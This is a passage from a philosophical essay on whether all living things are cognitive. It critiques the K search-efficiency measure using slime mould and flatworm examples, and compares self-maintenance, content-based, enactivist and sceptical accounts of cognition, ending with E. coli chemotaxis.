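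The amoeba has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, up a gradient of the signalling chemical cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which is the distance squared divided by a measure of how fast wandering cells spread, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. They take the real cell's time to be 100 seconds, so K, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two times, is between 2.18 and 2.30.

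Both time estimates are doubtful. A cell that covers 100 micrometres in 100 seconds moves at 60 micrometres per minute, but protrusions of 3 micrometres every 15 seconds would carry it forward by at most about 12 micrometres per minute. At that speed the journey takes about 500 seconds, and K falls to between 1.5 and 1.6. The random-walk estimate is too short, which makes K too low. It is roughly the time a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, and finding one particular spot takes longer. In a space without walls the average time to find that spot is infinite, and in a dish it depends on the dish's size, so K would too.

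The number is far larger in the flatworm example. Barium chloride blocks some of the channels cells use to control their voltage. In an earlier study, worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* kept in it usually lost their heads within three days, then grew new heads that tolerated barium. The process took 37 days in all. About 2,700 gene transcripts, or 2% of those known for the species, were either more active or less active than usual in the new heads. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it was not a permanent genetic change.

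Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm needed 3.2 million seconds, which makes it about 10²¹ times more efficient and gives a K of about 21. (One sentence in the paper gives the saving as ten-billion-fold, which does not match.)

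The authors call this estimate conservative, but the number ten is an assumption, and K depends on it almost entirely. The same calculation with other numbers gives these results:

| Genes that must change | Possible combinations | K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 43.7 |

The calculation also assumes that a worm gains nothing until all ten changes are right. If each correct change helped a little, the cells could test genes one at a time, and 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 in one 30-hour cycle. Many of the 21 orders of magnitude may therefore come from how the problem was set up rather than from the worm's skill at solving it.

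Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random walk it uses for comparison. They expect critics to say that organisms obviously beat blind search, and reply that K turns this truism into a quantity that people can measure, compare and refute. Calculating K does require people to state their assumptions. It is most reliable for comparing two organisms, or one organism at two times, on the same task, because the random walk then cancels out. The slime moulds that doubled their speed across quinine bridges raised their K by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, however long a random walk would have taken. In such cases, though, K gives no more information than the crossing times themselves.

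Comparing an amoeba's 2 with a flatworm's 21 is much less meaningful, because the amoeba's number comes from a cell crossing a dish and the flatworm's from an imagined search through combinations of genes. Yet a main purpose of the measure is to put such different systems on one axis.

Intelligence as measured by K is still an ability to search well, even though each search is a process. K compares average costs over many possible searches, so it describes how well an organism would generally do, as a power rating describes what a kettle can do.

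### Sleep, stored memory and dormant slime mould

If intelligence were literally the activity of solving problems, it would come and go several times a day. A chess player in dreamless sleep is solving no problems, but people still consider the player intelligent. The sleeping brain is still processing something, but that doesn't show that intelligence is a process, because a player who is busy cooking still has the ability to play chess even though none of the brain's processing is then about chess.

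Stored memory raises a similar difficulty. Karen Alim, who studied the slime mould's tubes at the Max Planck institute MPIDS, suggests in its press release *How to have memories without having a brain* that the network's architecture could itself serve as "memory of the past". The widening of tubes near food is a process, but the pattern that remains is a state. Maturana denies that memories are stored pictures, but this does not remove the difficulty, because the change in the tubes still has to last even though it may not be a picture of anything.

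Defenders of the process view can reply that capacities and stores count as part of intelligence only because of the processes they support. A thick tube in a slime mould would not be a memory if it never affected where the cell went next. This reply is plausible, and slime moulds allow a fairly clear test of it because they can stop almost all activity for weeks and then resume.

Slime moulds trained to tolerate salt are the obvious test case because they kept that tolerance through a month of dormancy. CNRS's announcement, *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, describes them as storing "the knowledge" during that time, but the dried cells only kept their extra sodium and did not explore, choose food or avoid anything.

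Suppose two trained cells dry out side by side with the same amount of sodium, and an experimenter later revives one and throws the other away. If a store counts as memory only when some process later uses it, the revived cell had a memory while it was dormant and the discarded one did not, although the two cells did not differ at the time. This is hard to accept. The natural fix is to count a store as memory if it *would* affect behaviour once the cell was active again. Memory is then a capacity, which a dormant cell has even while no relevant process is happening.

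The reply therefore holds in a weaker form. A memory for salt has to be defined by what the cell does when it meets salt, but it does not follow that the memory exists only while the cell is doing it. By the same reasoning, cognition is best understood as a process, since a dormant cell is not engaged in it. Intelligence is best understood as the capacity to carry out that process well.

The notion of a capacity needs limits, however, or a spore would count as able to do everything that the slime mould it might become can do. A sleeping person needs only to wake, and a dried slime mould needs water and a few hours, but a spore has to grow a new body. It seems reasonable to say that the sleeper and the dried slime mould have kept their abilities, and that the spore does not yet have them. A dormant slime mould can also lose its abilities without any obvious sign, and the surest way to check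 is to add water and see whether they return.

*Cognition spaces* (2026), by Solé, Seoane, Levin and colleagues, defines even cognition as a "graded capacity to sense, process, and act upon information". Its wording differs from Maturana's, but the two definitions can agree about most cases, because a capacity to process information can be observed only when it is used. They disagree about the dormant cell, which has the capacity but is barely carrying out the process of living.

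Calling intelligence a process or a capacity also affects what we attribute it to. Solé and colleagues argue that when a slime mould finds the shortest path through a maze, the solution comes from the organism and the experimenter's walls together, which they call hybrid cognition. No part of the cell computes the path "in any representational sense". If intelligence were the process of finding the path, the walls would be part of it. A capacity is easier to attribute to the organism, because the same slime mould can go from one maze to another, and no path is found without it.

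Solé and colleagues also have a different idea of "graded" from the one behind K. They place organisms and artificial systems without neurons along three axes, spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and give the positions no units. Known systems form clusters separated by large gaps, which they attribute to evolutionary history, physical limits and what people have so far managed to build. They chose the positions by judgement, so the gaps are weaker evidence than gaps between measurements would be. But if cognition varies along several dimensions, no single number can rank an amoeba against a flatworm.

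The process view and mental testing could still disagree about whether intelligence is a stable trait. Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. K is defined for one organism in one problem space, and a high value in one space does not imply a high value in another. Most experiments on slime moulds compare groups on a single task, so they cannot show whether slime moulds have a general ability. A biologist could test this by putting many plasmodia of different strains through a maze, a choice between foods and a series of quinine bridges, several times each. If the same strains consistently did best on all three, slime moulds would have something like a general ability, though it might be nothing more than a fast flow of fluid. If strains that were good at one task were no better than average at the others, "intelligence"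 would be a label for a collection of separate skills.

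## Whether information processing is enough for cognition

People who hold that all life is cognitive often rely on a short argument:

1. Cognition is information processing.
2. Every living thing processes information.
3. So every living thing is cognitive.

Few biologists would dispute that every living thing processes information, in the sense that signals change its internal state, combine with other or earlier signals, and alter what it does. For example, even a bacterium that cannot swim switches on its genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce.

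The conclusion does not follow, though, if "cognition is information processing" means only that all cognition is information processing. All cats are mammals, but a dog is a mammal without being a cat. The argument needs the converse claim, that all information processing is cognition, whereas cognitive scientists have traditionally asserted the first claim.

Hardly anyone argues that all information processing is cognition. The usual claim is that information processing counts as cognition when it meets some further condition. If every living thing processes information in a way that meets that condition, then every living thing has some form of cognition, so the dispute is largely about what the condition should be. Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether everything an organism does is cognitive.

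### Thermostats and phones

A household thermostat might turn the heating on when the room falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 20. At 19 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last below 18 or above 20. The thermostat therefore keeps one bit of information about the past, combines it with the present temperature, and acts on the result. It meets the definition of information processing as well as a bacterium does, and a phone far exceeds it.

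Setting a minimum amount of processing would not help. *E. coli* obtains a few hundredths of a bit per second about the gradient it is climbing, while a phone handles thousands of bits per second during a call. Any threshold low enough to include the bacterium also includes the phone. Someone could accept that both are cognitive, but then calling bacteria cognitive would tell us very little about them.

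### Cognition for staying alive

A thermostat processes information, but on Lyon's biogenic approach it isn't cognitive, because nothing it detects is good or bad for it. On this view, information processing is cognition only if it helps to maintain the system that does it.

Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, tests this condition on a robot cell that engineers have programmed to swim away from water too hot or too cold for its motors. The robot has something like a goal, but it could hold its temperature perfectly while its battery ran flat, because nothing connects the two. In *E. coli*, damage to the flagella keeps the cell from reaching food, and without food it cannot maintain any of its parts, including the flagella. So a failure anywhere eventually threatens the whole cell. Sims also considers a moon, which slows down as it nears the farthest point of its orbit. This isn't anticipation,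 because the moon has nothing to maintain, and neither it nor any ancestor learned to slow down.

Sims cites the philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich for the idea that control in organisms is a heterarchy, in which mechanisms regulate one another and no single one controls the rest. In chemotaxis, for example, the receptors control the kinase CheA, which controls the motors and also activates the enzyme that removes methyl groups from the receptors. A thermostat lacks this mutual regulation because the heating never adjusts the thermostat's settings.

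However, the robot's goals are disconnected because it was designed that way. An engineer could make it seek a charger, slow down to save power, and give up a comfortable temperature when its battery was low. Sims claims that such machines consist of separate modules, "at least currently", and suspects that a cognitive machine would need something like a metabolism. There is still no argument that cognition requires metabolism itself rather than well-connected goals.

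The self-maintenance condition also has trouble accounting for some human thinking. A patient in intensive care may depend on machines for breath, food and warmth and still do mental arithmetic, which contributes nothing to keeping the patient alive. Defenders can point out that the patient's cells still maintain themselves, and that humans evolved brains capable of arithmetic because thinking generally helped them to survive. But the first reply is about the cells, not the arithmetic, and the second links thinking to survival only through evolutionary history. Self-maintenance seems to explain why organisms have cognition better than it identifies which of their processes are cognitive.

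On this view, no current machine is cognitive, however well it reasons, because its existence does not depend on what it does. A machine that had to keep rebuilding itself might qualify. Lyon and Keijzer set the question aside because, for a biologist who wants to know how organisms achieve cognition, whether engineers can reproduce it is "beside the point".

### Cognition by degrees

Solé and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a permissive definition would make every responsive system cognitive. They ask how systems differ rather than propose a stricter definition, and they place cells, brains and machines in a common space. For organisms with neurons and their artificial counterparts, the dimensions of this space are agency, computational complexity and interaction with other agents. Most existing artificial systems have high complexity and low agency.

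Agency, in their sense, is a system's ability to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so as to keep itself in existence. They express it in two steps. Let V measure how far a system is from breaking down for good, through starvation for example, and let π be its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected viability over a period T is

J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt]

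and agency is the size of the change in J when the policy changes:

A = |∂J/∂π|

A thermostat has zero agency in this sense because its decisions don't affect how long it lasts. For a starving bacterium in a food gradient, steering greatly affects survival. In a uniform broth, the same cell gains nothing by steering, so it loses this part of its agency even though its receptors and motors work exactly as before. Agency in this sense therefore depends on the environment as well as the cell.

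Taken literally, the formula implies that the best-adapted cell would have hardly any agency. If a cell already tumbled at the best possible rate, a slight change in that rate would barely affect its survival, so the derivative would be close to zero. Comparing how long the cell survives with and without steering would avoid this problem.

Treating cognition as a matter of degree can still make it apply to too many things. Temperature is a matter of degree, yet every object has one, and if every signal-processing device were slightly cognitive, thermostats would still be cognitive. Solé and colleagues can give a thermostat a score of zero for agency but not for computation, and they give no rule for combining the two scores. Their approach is more useful for describing how systems differ than for deciding whether the formal argument is sound.

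It implies that machines differ from organisms in their position in a shared space. Solé and colleagues say that present machines have low agency because people can pause, copy or restart them without loss and choose their goals. They suggest closing the gap by combining artificial computation with living material.

### Adams on garage doors and thoughts

Fred Adams argues in *Cognition Wars* (2018) that cognition requires states with content, meaning that they are about something and can be true or false. This condition has nothing to do with staying alive. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, but smoke is never false, even if something else produced it. The sentence "there is a fire" can be false, and so can a belief.

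Adams also distinguishes thinking from sensing. Someone who feels a room getting warmer also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because the warming is that rise in energy. But the person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. A thought presents its subject in a particular way, which requires concepts. Adams therefore accepts that cognition is information processing but adds that the processing must turn information into meaning.

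Adams says that plants and bacteria have sensors but no concepts. A plant that folds its leaves in the cold is doing the same kind of thing as a garage door that stops closing when its sensor detects a car. It is harmless for biologists to say that a plant "decides", as long as they mean the word as a metaphor.

In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo agree that fixed reactions to present stimuli are not cognitive, but argue that plants do more than react in this way. Plants can monitor more than 20 features of their surroundings and combine them. In an experiment by Li and Zhang, thale cress seedlings grew in a bottle with ordinary jelly above and salty jelly below. Their roots at first grew downwards in response to gravity, which would have taken them into the salty layer. When the salt level around them rose slightly, they curved back up before touching that layer.

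Segundo-Ortin and Calvo caution that a simple rule might explain such results, because a strong enough salt signal could override gravity. Many apparent cases of integration amount to adding up weighted cues and acting if the total passes a threshold. A plant that responded to either of two cues alone, but not to both together or to neither, could not be using such a rule, because if each cue is enough to pass the threshold alone, the two together must pass it too. Testing for this would be useful, though a garage door with a second sensor and a few more transistors could also pass the test.

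Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a variable supply. When the constant pot supplied enough to live on, the plants grew more roots there. When it did not, they grew more in the variable pot. A gambler who needs more money than a safe bet can provide should also take a risk. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report that the experimenters concluded peas respond strategically.

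The same pattern could arise if each root responded only to the nutrients around it. Suppose growth follows an S-shaped curve, c²/(c² + 25), where c is the nutrient concentration and the numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Constant pot | Growth there | Variable pot | Average growth there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor conditions | 3 | 0.26 | 0 half the time, 6 half the time | 0.30 |
| Rich conditions | 10 | 0.80 | 5 half the time, 15 half the time | 0.70 |

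No root compares the pots, yet the plant as a whole favours risk when nutrients are scarce and safety when they are plentiful. Growing peas at a series of constant nutrient concentrations would show how root growth varies with concentration. If that relationship correctly predicted how plants divide their roots between two pots, the two-pot experiment would be weaker evidence of a decision.

The Cretan mallow is a better counterexample to the claim that plants react only to the here and now, because its leaves turn at night towards the coming sunrise. Adams doubts that this is the right sort of anticipation and says that it depends on the mechanism, since full cognitive anticipation involves representing the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that Adams has confused what needs explaining with the explanation. They argue that the mallow could anticipate the sunrise without representing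 it, and that requiring representations from the start assumes that every theory of cognition without them is false.

They are right about the mallow's ability, but mechanisms also matter. A motorized solar panel with a clock also turns east during the night, and most people would want to know how the mallow differs from the panel before calling the plant's turning cognitive. Defining cognition by behaviour alone would beg the question against Adams in turn. The plant experiments therefore count against Adams's claim that plants live in the present, but they leave open whether plants have states that can be true or false.

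### Looking further ahead

Sims agrees with Adams that intentionality, the property of being about something, is the mark of the cognitive, but denies that it has to involve concepts.

Sims begins with what cognitive scientists study. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in view, without calculating where it will land. Psychologists treat this as a problem in cognitive science, although the solution needs no concepts. Adams could answer that much of cognitive science is not really about cognition, but he defends the criterion by appeal to what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition". He would then need another way to choose which of them to listen to, and choosing only those whose subjects meet the criterion would be circular.

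Sims then proposes a continuum from weak to strong intentionality. The weak end requires an organism to have learned, in its own life or through the evolution of its ancestors, that one condition regularly precedes another. When it detects the first, it prepares for the second, which puts it at some immediate disadvantage but serves its long-term survival. At the strong end are human beliefs and plans, which can concern events years away and need not lead to any action, as when someone in Edinburgh believes that black widow spiders are poisonous but never meets one.

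Some strains of wild yeast begin to make the machinery for digesting galactose, a less preferred sugar, while they still have glucose. Wang and colleagues, cited by Sims, found that they can start up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. The yeast responds to falling glucose by preparing for it to run out. If glucose dips slightly in surroundings that remain rich in it, the yeast spends energy on machinery it doesn't need. Sims counts this as an inaccurate state, which gives a primitive version of the error that Adams asks for.

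This also answers part of the over-inclusion objection. Sims's standard excludes processes that only correct a disturbance after it happens, such as restoring a cell's salt balance. Every organism may do something cognitive, but much of what it does is ordinary regulation.

Anticipation is hard to separate from reflex, though. A person blinks before an approaching ball reaches the eye, briefly losing sight to protect it. An approaching object regularly precedes an impact, and human ancestors evolved the response, so the blink appears to fit the rule. Yet Sims contrasts reflexes with weak intentionality.

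The continuum also ranks organisms strangely because it measures how far ahead they look. A beech tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten is preparing for months of winter, while the fielder looks only a few seconds ahead. Sims uses foresight only as a first approximation and allows that a full account would need other measures, such as whether an organism can combine representations in new ways. But those measures set human thought apart, and they are much closer to what Adams means by concepts. The continuum makes it plausible that meaning comes in degrees, but it does not show that the beech, the yeast and the fielder differ only in degree.

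Adams's standard also has awkward results. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith counts the processes that guide a fish round a reef as cognition, and many psychologists would agree. If fish lack concepts in Adams's sense, the argument that excludes plants also excludes fish, along with much of what animal cognition researchers study.

### Continuity without information processing

Adams and his critics mostly agree that cognition is at least information processing. Some philosophers who hold that mind is continuous with life reject even that. Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, explains that such views are easy to confuse because they can agree about which things have minds but differ about which properties make something a mind. For example, two people can agree that all living things are cognitive and disagree completely about what cognition is.

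The philosopher Evan Thompson calls cognition sense-making. A living thing produces and maintains itself, and its needs give value to what is around it. Sugar is food only for an organism that can use it. On this view, the significance of sugar comes from its relation to a cell's way of life, and is not a message the cell picks up from the water. Thompson, like Maturana and Varela, applies this to every organism, and adds that the continuity of life and mind includes the subjective side of experience.

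Thompson, Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo are all enactivists, but Froese and Di Paolo think that sense-making is not enough for cognition and that cognition requires a nervous system. So the claim that cognition is information processing and the claim that all living things have cognition are independent, and every combination of accepting or rejecting them has defenders.

| | All living things are cognitive | Only some living things are cognitive |
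|---|---|---|
| Cognition is information processing | Lyon and Cheng; *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* | Adams |
| Cognition is something else, such as sense-making | Maturana and Varela; Thompson | Froese and Di Paolo |

If the enactivists are right, the first premise of the formal argument is false, though its conclusion could still be true for a different reason. The relevant evidence would then be about how organisms maintain themselves, rather than whether bacteria process information.

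The objection has some force, because Shannon's measure does not account for what matters to an organism. A physicist can use the same formula to calculate how many bits a cell's state carries about aspartate, temperature, or the position of the microscope. Biologists choose to measure aspartate because of what the cell needs and how its ancestors lived. Once they have chosen, they can use the number of bits to work out how fast the cell can climb an aspartate gradient, which they cannot do with the idea of sense-making alone. The two approaches seem more complementary here than they do in the debate between them.

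Lyon and Keijzer object more narrowly to treating minds as digital computers. They argue that the comparison was modelled on human thought from the beginning. When the mathematician Alan Turing described his imaginary computing machine in 1936, "computers" were people who did calculations by following written procedures, and the machine mechanized their work. Early researchers in artificial intelligence then tested programs on chess, logic and conversation. This left them with the problem of how symbols that a system rearranges by rule come to mean anything to it, which philosophers call the symbol-grounding problem. Lyon and Keijzer also mention that the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had founded the view that the mind is like a program, later called it "utopian" and "science fiction".

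However, the origin of an idea does not limit its use. Clerks inspired Turing's machine, but engineers now use computers to control lifts and biologists use them to model bacteria. The symbol-grounding problem is a stronger objection, but it concerns symbols that a designer has to interpret. Methyl groups on a receptor act directly on the kinase, so they need no interpreter.

Lyon and Keijzer still give information a role. They say a state of affairs conveys information for an organism if it stimulates the organism to adaptive behaviour, so the same event may inform one species but not another. They also resist the conclusion that all life is cognitive and prefer to start from the coordination of sensing and movement. They consider it almost empty to call cognition information processing without specifying the kind.

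### A framework that joins the two

*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* tries to combine the enactivists' emphasis on self-maintenance with the language of computation. The paper defines information as a difference that makes a difference to how a system regulates its interactions with its surroundings, so usefulness is part of the definition. It defines computation as the physical transformation of information through a system's own dynamics, which requires neither symbols nor a program. A living body computes by changing shape, voltage or chemistry. On this account, every organism is cognitive because it uses information to govern what it does.

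If computation is just organized physical change, much of the disagreement between Thompson and the cognitive scientists disappears, because an enactivist can accept that cells compute without accepting that they manipulate stored representations of the world. But this definition also covers many things that are not alive. The paper discusses alloys that return to an earlier shape when heated, and networks of springs that slowly deform under strain. Buckley and colleagues showed that such networks, when repeatedly disturbed, can settle into arrangements that reduce the strain better and better, which the paper describes as learning.

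Dodig-Crnkovic calls these processes "proto-cognition" and reserves cognition proper for living systems, because materials do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. On this view, self-maintenance separates a cell from a spring network that also stores information about its past and improves with experience. K is then life, or a condition that only living things are known to meet. It follows by definition that every living thing is cognitive, so experiments on slime moulds or peas can show how organisms are cognitive but not whether they are.

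The paper offers a test. If cognition depends on organization across a whole body, disrupting the connections between its parts should impair regulation even when signalling within each part still works. Flatworms that grew two heads after experimenters blocked their gap junctions fit this prediction. But any account in which cells coordinate their growth would predict much the same result. Testing the framework itself would require a case where treating the tissue as cognitive led to a different prediction from treating it as a set of coupled switches.

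The paper's wording is also stronger than its evidence in places. It explicitly does not attribute human-like feeling to single cells, but its definition of "sentience" includes "meaningful experiences of preference". A reader can easily take evidence that bacteria avoid toxins to mean that toxins feel bad to them.

### Doubts about finding a definition

All these proposals offer a mark of the cognitive, a condition that would pick out every cognitive process and nothing else. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can provide one at present. Philosophers want a mark to correctly identify cognitive systems, help scientists choose between rival research traditions, and show which disciplines belong to cognitive science and deserve its funding. Microbiologists, for instance, could use it to decide whether to build links with psychologists.

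Facchin says that the search for a mark of cognition, a criterion for what counts as cognitive, mixes the aim of identifying a scientific kind with that of matching ordinary intuition. To do the jobs expected of it, a mark must capture a scientific kind, as "strontium" does in chemistry. But philosophers often defend a proposed mark by saying that cognition obviously involves representation, or obviously requires reasons. Ordinary intuition once grouped two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, together as jade, and there is no reason to expect it to do better with cognition.

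Scientists disagree about what cognition is, so asking them does not settle whether information processing is enough for it. Some treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, some as activity in networks of simple units, and others as the changing behaviour of a system made up of brain, body and surroundings. Each tradition suggests its own mark of cognition and makes progress by its own standards. Facchin concludes that there are no grounds for preferring one mark to another.

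This is a good reason not to expect an agreed definition soon, but it doesn't show that cognition isn't a scientific kind. Physicists and chemists had rival traditions about heat before one was accepted. The traditions may also be less opposed than this suggests, since a single study can draw on more than one. In the measurements of *E. coli*, the cell is treated as both an information channel and a moving body.

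*Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* (Gough, 2023) examines two proposed criteria for cognition based on the free energy principle. This theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes organisms as keeping down free energy, a measure of how far what they sense departs from what they predict. Corcoran and colleagues hold that a system is cognitive if it can consider possibilities detached from its present situation, such as what would happen if it acted differently. Sims and Kiverstein require only that it choose actions that reduce its expected future free energy, which they think even a single *E. coli* does.

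Gough points out that neither side denies the ability that the other calls cognition. Both can agree that people imagine alternatives, that bacteria prepare for what is coming, and that biologists should explain how each ability arose. Calling either ability "cognition" explains nothing further about it. Refusing to use the word for bacteria doesn't belittle them, just as someone can deny that a robot is alive and still be astonished by what it does.

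According to Gough, a description of cognition should summarize what researchers have found, draw attention to interesting phenomena, and help people in different fields work together. A precise definition that takes sides on whether bacteria are cognitive does all of these badly, because half the people it should bring together will reject it. This argument is persuasive about how scientists use the word, but less so as a reply to someone who thinks there is a fact about whether a bacterium is cognitive, since that fact might exist even if no scientist needed it.

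In *Demarcating cognition*, Keijzer (2020) recommends choosing which things to study instead of defining cognition. Geologists once thought it absurd that continents could move, but they agreed on which land masses they were arguing about, so evidence could change their minds. Cognition researchers lack such agreement because they judge by intuition what counts as cognition. Keijzer proposes that they study living systems, and introduces the word "cobolism" for all the ways an organism uses structures, processes and outside events to support its metabolism. The idea of cognition can then change as biologists learn more.

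In 2006 Keijzer helped write the criterion that limited minimal cognition to sensing that guides movement. The new domain includes plants and bacteria that cannot swim. It also assumes that all life has cognition, so it cannot support the conclusion of the formal argument. Its value depends on whether research organized this way finds principles common to different organisms, and whether researchers would otherwise have missed them. Lee similarly values the cognitive view of plants for the experiments it prompts.

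### What each view adds to an account of chemotaxis

Biologists can already give a chemical account of how *E. coli* steers without using the word "cognition". A view about cognition is useful here if it explains or predicts something that the chemical account leaves out.

Treating the *E. coli* chemotaxis pathway as information processing let Mattingly and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast a cell could climb a chemical gradient, and compare real cells with it. The chemistry alone would not have given them that limit. But the same calculation would apply to a machine that ran and tumbled, so it is no reason to call the process cognitive.

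Requiring self-maintenance helps explain what counts as an error. *E. coli* climbs gradients of methyl-aspartate, the chemical used in those experiments, although it cannot feed on it. The receptor binds methyl-aspartate as it normally binds aspartate, so nothing has gone wrong chemically. A biologist can say that the cell has gone to the wrong place only by considering what it needs and what the response did for its ancestors. This also suggests an experiment in which a population lives for many generations where an attractant never accompanies food and swimming towards it reduces fitness. Selection should weaken the response, as it weakened the link between lactose and maltose.

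Adams would use the same case to argue that the cell has no thought about food. Its internal state responds to whatever binds the receptor and does not distinguish aspartate from an imitation, just as sensing warmth does not distinguish temperature from molecular motion. This view is useful mainly as a warning against saying that the cell "believes" there is food ahead. It could also guide research. The adaptation equation predicts that a cell will not learn to ignore methyl-aspartate after several fruitless climbs while still approaching aspartate, and a cell that did so would be much harder for Adams to dismiss.

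Chemotaxis falls near the weak end of the continuum. A rising concentration suggests a higher one shortly, so a cell that keeps swimming acts on what it is likely to meet a few seconds later. This description groups chemotaxis with the yeast's preparation for galactose, but it doesn't improve the prediction of how long a run will last. The free-energy version would contribute more if someone used it to derive a quantity that biologists now have to measure, such as the ten-second recovery time or the resting level of the kinases. Otherwise it restates what the equation already describes.

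Enactivists emphasize that the cell's movement changes what it senses. Because of this feedback, Mattingly and colleagues had to use a directed measure of information. They did not need the idea of sense-making to see this, but treating the cell as a passive receiver would have given the wrong value.

A sceptic such as Gough can accept all these results without using the word "cognition". But psychologists would then lose a reason to take an interest in the cell. The idea of testing *E. coli* for associative learning comes from psychology, and a biochemist with a complete wiring diagram of the cell would have little reason to try it.
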